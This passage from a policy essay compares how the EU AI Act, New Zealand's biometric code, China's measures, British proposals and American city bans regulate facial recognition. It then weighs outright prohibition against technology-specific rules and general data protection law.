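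There is a case for leaving training data out of biometric rules. Researchers need varied faces to measure whether a system fails more often for some groups, and a total ban would stop careful projects along with careless ones. But leaving it out means that people whose faces are used for training must rely mainly on data protection law, despite that law's difficulties with training data.

### Live identification by police

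Article 5(1)(h) forbids police to use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, except where strictly necessary for one of three objectives:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine and present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack;
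- to locate or identify someone suspected of an offence listed in an annex, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

Police can rely on these exceptions only if their member state has passed its own law allowing live scanning, and each state may allow all three uses, some or none. Police then need approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours, and must stop and delete the data if approval is refused. They also have to limit the time, the area and the people sought. If a child has been kidnapped, for example, the European Commission expects the police to define a perimeter and a duration for the search.

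No rule of this kind applied in *Bridges*, where the police could put almost anyone on a watch list. Such a rule would also exclude much of the police's use of facial recognition in London. The Commission says police may not use live recognition to find a shoplifter. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Most of the 86 were not suspected of a new offence, so a search for them would hardly fit any of the three objectives.

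The ban covers only law enforcement. It does not apply to a supermarket that scans for thieves on its own account, but it would if the police had delegated the task to the supermarket and supervised it. The ban also does not apply at border checkpoints, because the Act does not count them as publicly accessible.

"Real-time" is the word most open to evasion. Facial recognition is real-time when a concert venue scans visitors as they arrive, but not when police run the recordings through the software after an incident. The European Commission suggests that a delay is significant once the person has probably left the place. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament extended facial recognition to all petty offences, including attending a banned assembly, ahead of the Budapest Pride march in June. Civil liberties groups argued that the system could return results fast enough to count as real-time.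 If they are wrong, the strict limits on real-time use do not apply, even though a marcher would have the same reason to stay at home. Tens of thousands marched anyway, and the police announced that they would not penalise participants.

### Later searches, categories and the new dates

Article 26(10) of the AI Act requires police to get approval from a court or an administrative authority before a facial recognition search of recordings, or to request it within 48 hours. It forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. Police may not base a decision that harms someone solely on a match, and they must document every search.

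Police do not need approval, however, when they first identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. Identifying a suspect is probably the most common reason for a face search. The rule would therefore have done little for the protester in Vienna, since officers already suspected him and wanted to know who he was. The Austrian data protection authority had suggested prior approval based on the older Directive, which was more demanding than what the AI Act requires.

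The Act prohibits only some kinds of biometric categorisation. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. A shop may still estimate customers' age and sex, and a developer may label a lawfully acquired dataset by skin colour to check it for bias. A separate ban on inferring emotions covers only workplaces and schools, so it would not have stopped the Brazilian clothing chain that analysed its customers' expressions.

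Systems that the Act permits but considers high-risk must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These systems include most remote identification, emotion recognition and categorisation by sensitive traits. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety legislation.

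The postponement also delays the approval requirement for searches of recorded footage, because Article 26 belongs to the high-risk rules. The bans on scraping, live identification and categorisation still apply. Until the end of 2027, the AI Act therefore restricts police use of live facial recognition far more than police searches of recorded footage.

### New Zealand's code

New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner instead rewrote the general principles for biometric data. The Biometric Processing Privacy Code took effect on 3 November 2025 and gave organisations already using biometrics until 3 August 2026 to comply. It has the force of law and covers both public bodies and companies.

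Before collecting anyone's biometric information, an organisation must have grounds to believe that the system will work for its purpose and that no less intrusive method would do. It must also adopt safeguards and judge whether the benefit outweighs the risk to privacy, taking account of effects on Māori. It must tell people clearly what it is doing and whether there is an alternative. The code restricts the use of biometrics to infer emotions, health or characteristics such as ethnicity. An organisation that cannot yet show that its system works may run a trial for a limited time.

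In 2024, under the older, general Privacy Act, the supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island tried live facial recognition in 25 stores to find people with a record of violence or other harmful behaviour there. The cameras scanned faces about 226 million times, counting repeat visits. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the 1,742 alerts, or about one for every 187,000 scans. An independent evaluation estimated that serious harmful behaviour had fallen by 16%. In June 2025 the Commissioner, Michael Webster, found that the trial had complied with the Act, largely because the company deleted nearly all the faces within a minute and kept its watch list narrow.

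The code makes it harder to argue circularly that scanning is necessary because the purpose is to scan. An organisation now needs evidence that scanning works, and has to weigh the result against the intrusion. But the code gives no figure for how many scans are too many, and a company with results like those of Foodstuffs would probably pass. Ignoring a compliance notice from the Commissioner is an offence with a maximum fine of only NZ$10,000, though people who suffer harm can seek much larger sums from a tribunal.

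### China's measures

China's internet regulator and Ministry of Public Security issued measures on facial recognition that took effect on 1 June 2025. The measures build on a 2021 general data protection law that already treats facial data as sensitive.

- An organisation may not make facial recognition the only way to verify identity if another method would achieve the same purpose, and must offer an alternative to anyone who refuses.
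- In public places, cameras that recognise faces must be necessary for public security and have conspicuous signs. They are forbidden in hotel rooms, changing rooms and toilets.
- Face data must normally stay on the device that collected them, unless the person separately consents or another law allows otherwise.
- An organisation that stores the faces of 100,000 people must register with the authorities within 30 working days.

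The duty to offer an alternative addresses the problem that consent means little when a face scan is the only way to get in. It also follows earlier changes by city authorities. In April 2024 the Shanghai authorities told hotels to stop demanding face scans from guests who had shown valid identity documents, and other cities did the same.

The measures expressly exclude research on facial recognition and the training of algorithms, an even plainer omission than the one Goldenfein found in the AI Act. A resident can use them against a property manager who wants to scan her face at the gate, but they do little to limit the police or the rest of the state. They permit cameras in the street for "public security", and the ministry that runs the police helped to write them.

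### The British plans

The United Kingdom has no statute on facial recognition. The government consulted on one from December 2025 to February 2026 and published its response on 4 November. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the government "intends to introduce" a statutory framework for police and other public bodies, with a single oversight body. As of 17 November the government had not laid the Police Reform Bill before Parliament, according to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026).

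Under the plans, police could use facial recognition only when it was proportionate and based on intelligence, which the Home Office explains as a belief that wanted people "could be present in an area". That threshold is low because, based on the Metropolitan Police's arrest figures, wanted people could be present on almost any busy street in London. The AI Act's list of offences would restrict the police far more.

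The plans are stronger on enforcement. The new watchdog could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force that breaks the rules, and systems would need independent tests for bias. The Commissioner, William Webster, supports the plans' direction but asks how necessity and proportionality will be measured, whether the watchdog will have enough money, and how anyone will enforce the separate code planned for businesses.

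That code matters because shops are expanding their systems too. One of Britain's four largest supermarket chains is tripling its use of the supplier Facewatch, according to Biometric Update's *UK home secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. In *Two cameras, two rules*, the legal researcher William Page argues that private and police cameras in public spaces should meet the same standards. The people scanned can hardly tell the two apart, and a customer wrongly thrown out of her only local supermarket may suffer more than someone an officer questions for five minutes.

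Police use of facial recognition continues to grow. The government has paid £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans in England and Wales, so the practice will already be established when Parliament votes on rules for it.

### American bans and how police got around them

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition. Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020 by also banning private businesses from using it in places open to the public. Other legislatures set conditions on its use instead. Washington State does not let police treat a match as the sole basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion American police need to make an arrest. Such a rule addresses arrests like Christopher Gatlin's, where police had no evidence beyond the match.

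Some of these rules have not lasted. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023, after three years. Baltimore's ban on private use, which carried up to a year in prison, lapsed at the end of 2022. Virginia all but banned police use in 2021 and permitted it again, with conditions, a year later.

Police have also found ways around bans that remain in force. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies for at least five face searches since the ban, and that police in Austin, Texas, had received at least 13 from a neighbouring force. In New Orleans, an ordinance allowed searches only for particular suspects in serious cases. The newspaper found in 2025 that a private camera network had been scanning the streets and sending alerts to officers' phones for about two years. The police did not run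 the cameras themselves, so they could argue that the ordinance did not apply.

Still, these bans had a considerable effect. New York City has about ten times San Francisco's population and no ban, and its police used facial recognition in some 22,000 cases between 2016 and 2019. San Francisco's officers are known to have made five requests, and even if they made many more, the difference is very large. Portland's ban also helps explain why Amazon left face recognition out of its doorbells there. New York State suspended the technology in schools in 2020, and its education commissioner made the ban permanent in 2023. Few schools had installed it by then, so hardly anyone had an interest in evading the rule.

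| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it adds to general law | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on scraping | Applies since February 2025 | No balancing of interests | Training datasets, old databases, sellers with no EU market |
| EU limits on live police scanning | Apply since February 2025 | Named purposes, prior approval | Private operators, searches after a delay |
| EU approval for later searches | From 2 December 2027 | A court or authority checks some searches | First identification of a suspect |
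| New Zealand code | Fully applies since August 2026 | Evidence that the system works | Light penalties, no numerical limit |
| Chinese measures | Apply since June 2025 | A right to an alternative | Training, state surveillance |
| British plans | No bill before Parliament by mid-November | Watchdog with access to injunctions | Most details, including the rules for shops |
| American city bans | Vary; some have lapsed | No local use without a new vote | Searches by other agencies or private networks |

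### The case for prohibition

Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger called for a complete ban on facial recognition in their 2018 essay *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*. They argue that it differs from other surveillance because people cannot easily hide or change their faces, governments already hold photographs of most adults with their names, and the cameras are already in place. An agency therefore needs little more than software to begin watching everyone. They expect conditions such as warrants and notices to make matters worse over time, since each approved use funds the infrastructure and gets people used to it.

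The British experience gives this last argument some support. The police began with a few trials, and the government now proposes a law under which many more vans will operate. A ban is also easy to check, because a journalist can find out much more easily whether a city uses facial recognition at all than whether each use was strictly necessary.

Legislators, however, have rarely adopted a ban without exceptions, and there are reasons for some of them. Few people would refuse to let police search for a kidnapped child, but a camera network installed for that search can later be used to look for anyone else. Hartzog and Selinger can reasonably cite this risk as grounds for allowing no exceptions. But a total ban would also cover uses that threaten nobody's anonymity, such as unlocking a phone with a template that never leaves it, and that objection is harder for them to answer. A ban limited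 to identifying people in public spaces would avoid this problem and keep most of their argument.

### The case for specific rules

Gültekin-Várkonyi thinks EU legislators should have considered a technology-specific approach to risk, though she accepts that introducing one now would be difficult. The risk depends on the intended use, and a border-post camera that checks people at a known place and moment differs greatly from one that scans a crowd. As a practical step, she would extend data protection law's existing requirement for impact assessments to each application of facial recognition.

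Fundamental rights law is another argument for specific rules. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires a clear legal basis for interfering with people's data, and the AI Act does not supply one for the police. National parliaments therefore have to say who may search, for which crimes, in which databases and how long the police may keep the results. The Court of Justice has rejected general, indiscriminate retention of telephone and internet records to fight crime, but has accepted retention limited to certain groups or areas, such as stations and airports. Lawmakers could build similar limits into rules on live scanning. Arnold and colleagues found the existing rules in India, the EU and the United States insufficient, and likewise want India to create a legal framework for police use of facial recognition.

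Specific rules can become outdated, and their definitions can leave room for evasion, as the disputes over "real-time" and "untargeted" show. Responses to the British consultation propose several remedies. JUSTICE (2026), a legal reform organisation, would define the law's scope by what a tool does, such as identifying, matching or profiling people, so that it also covers future technology. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, would put the general rules and safeguards in a statute and the details in secondary legislation, which a government can change faster. However, a minister who can close loopholes quickly can usually also weaken the rules quickly.

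British campaigners disagree about whether to copy the AI Act. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* recommends a model inspired by it, with a short statutory list of legitimate purposes and independent authorisation. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warns that the Act's safeguards are "at best vague and at worst circumventable". The Act's list of purposes is much stricter than anything in British law, but its boundary between live and later searches is weak, and a British statute could adopt the list without that boundary.

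The EU has also shown that it can update specific rules quickly. In March 2026, members of the European Parliament agreed to add a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and the ban applied from 2 December. But it had unusually strong political support, and the same package postponed the duties for biometric systems.

### The case for general law, properly enforced

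Defenders of general data protection law can point out that the rules written for biometric systems depend on it. The AI Act leaves old databases, training sets and private live scanning largely to the GDPR, which the Future of Privacy Forum calls "the most comprehensive protection in facial recognition use-cases". The GDPR applied to Clearview although it doesn't mention scraping, and the Directive stopped Austrian police from relying on a law written for fingerprints. General principles don't list technologies, so engineers can't avoid them by building something that isn't on the list. On this view, legislators who keep writing new rules are avoiding the more routine work of giving regulators enough staff.

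Clearview has not paid its European data protection fines and continues to collect faces, but the AI Act would be no more effective against a company with no assets or clients in the EU. Regulators therefore have reason to pursue customers, directors and suppliers within their reach, whichever law they use.

General data protection law is weaker against a police force that obeys court orders but has a broad purpose, like the one in *Bridges*. The force's officers needed written rules on which people they could put on the watchlist, and better funding for the regulator would not have provided those rules. The British government now proposes to set them out in a code that it has not yet drafted.
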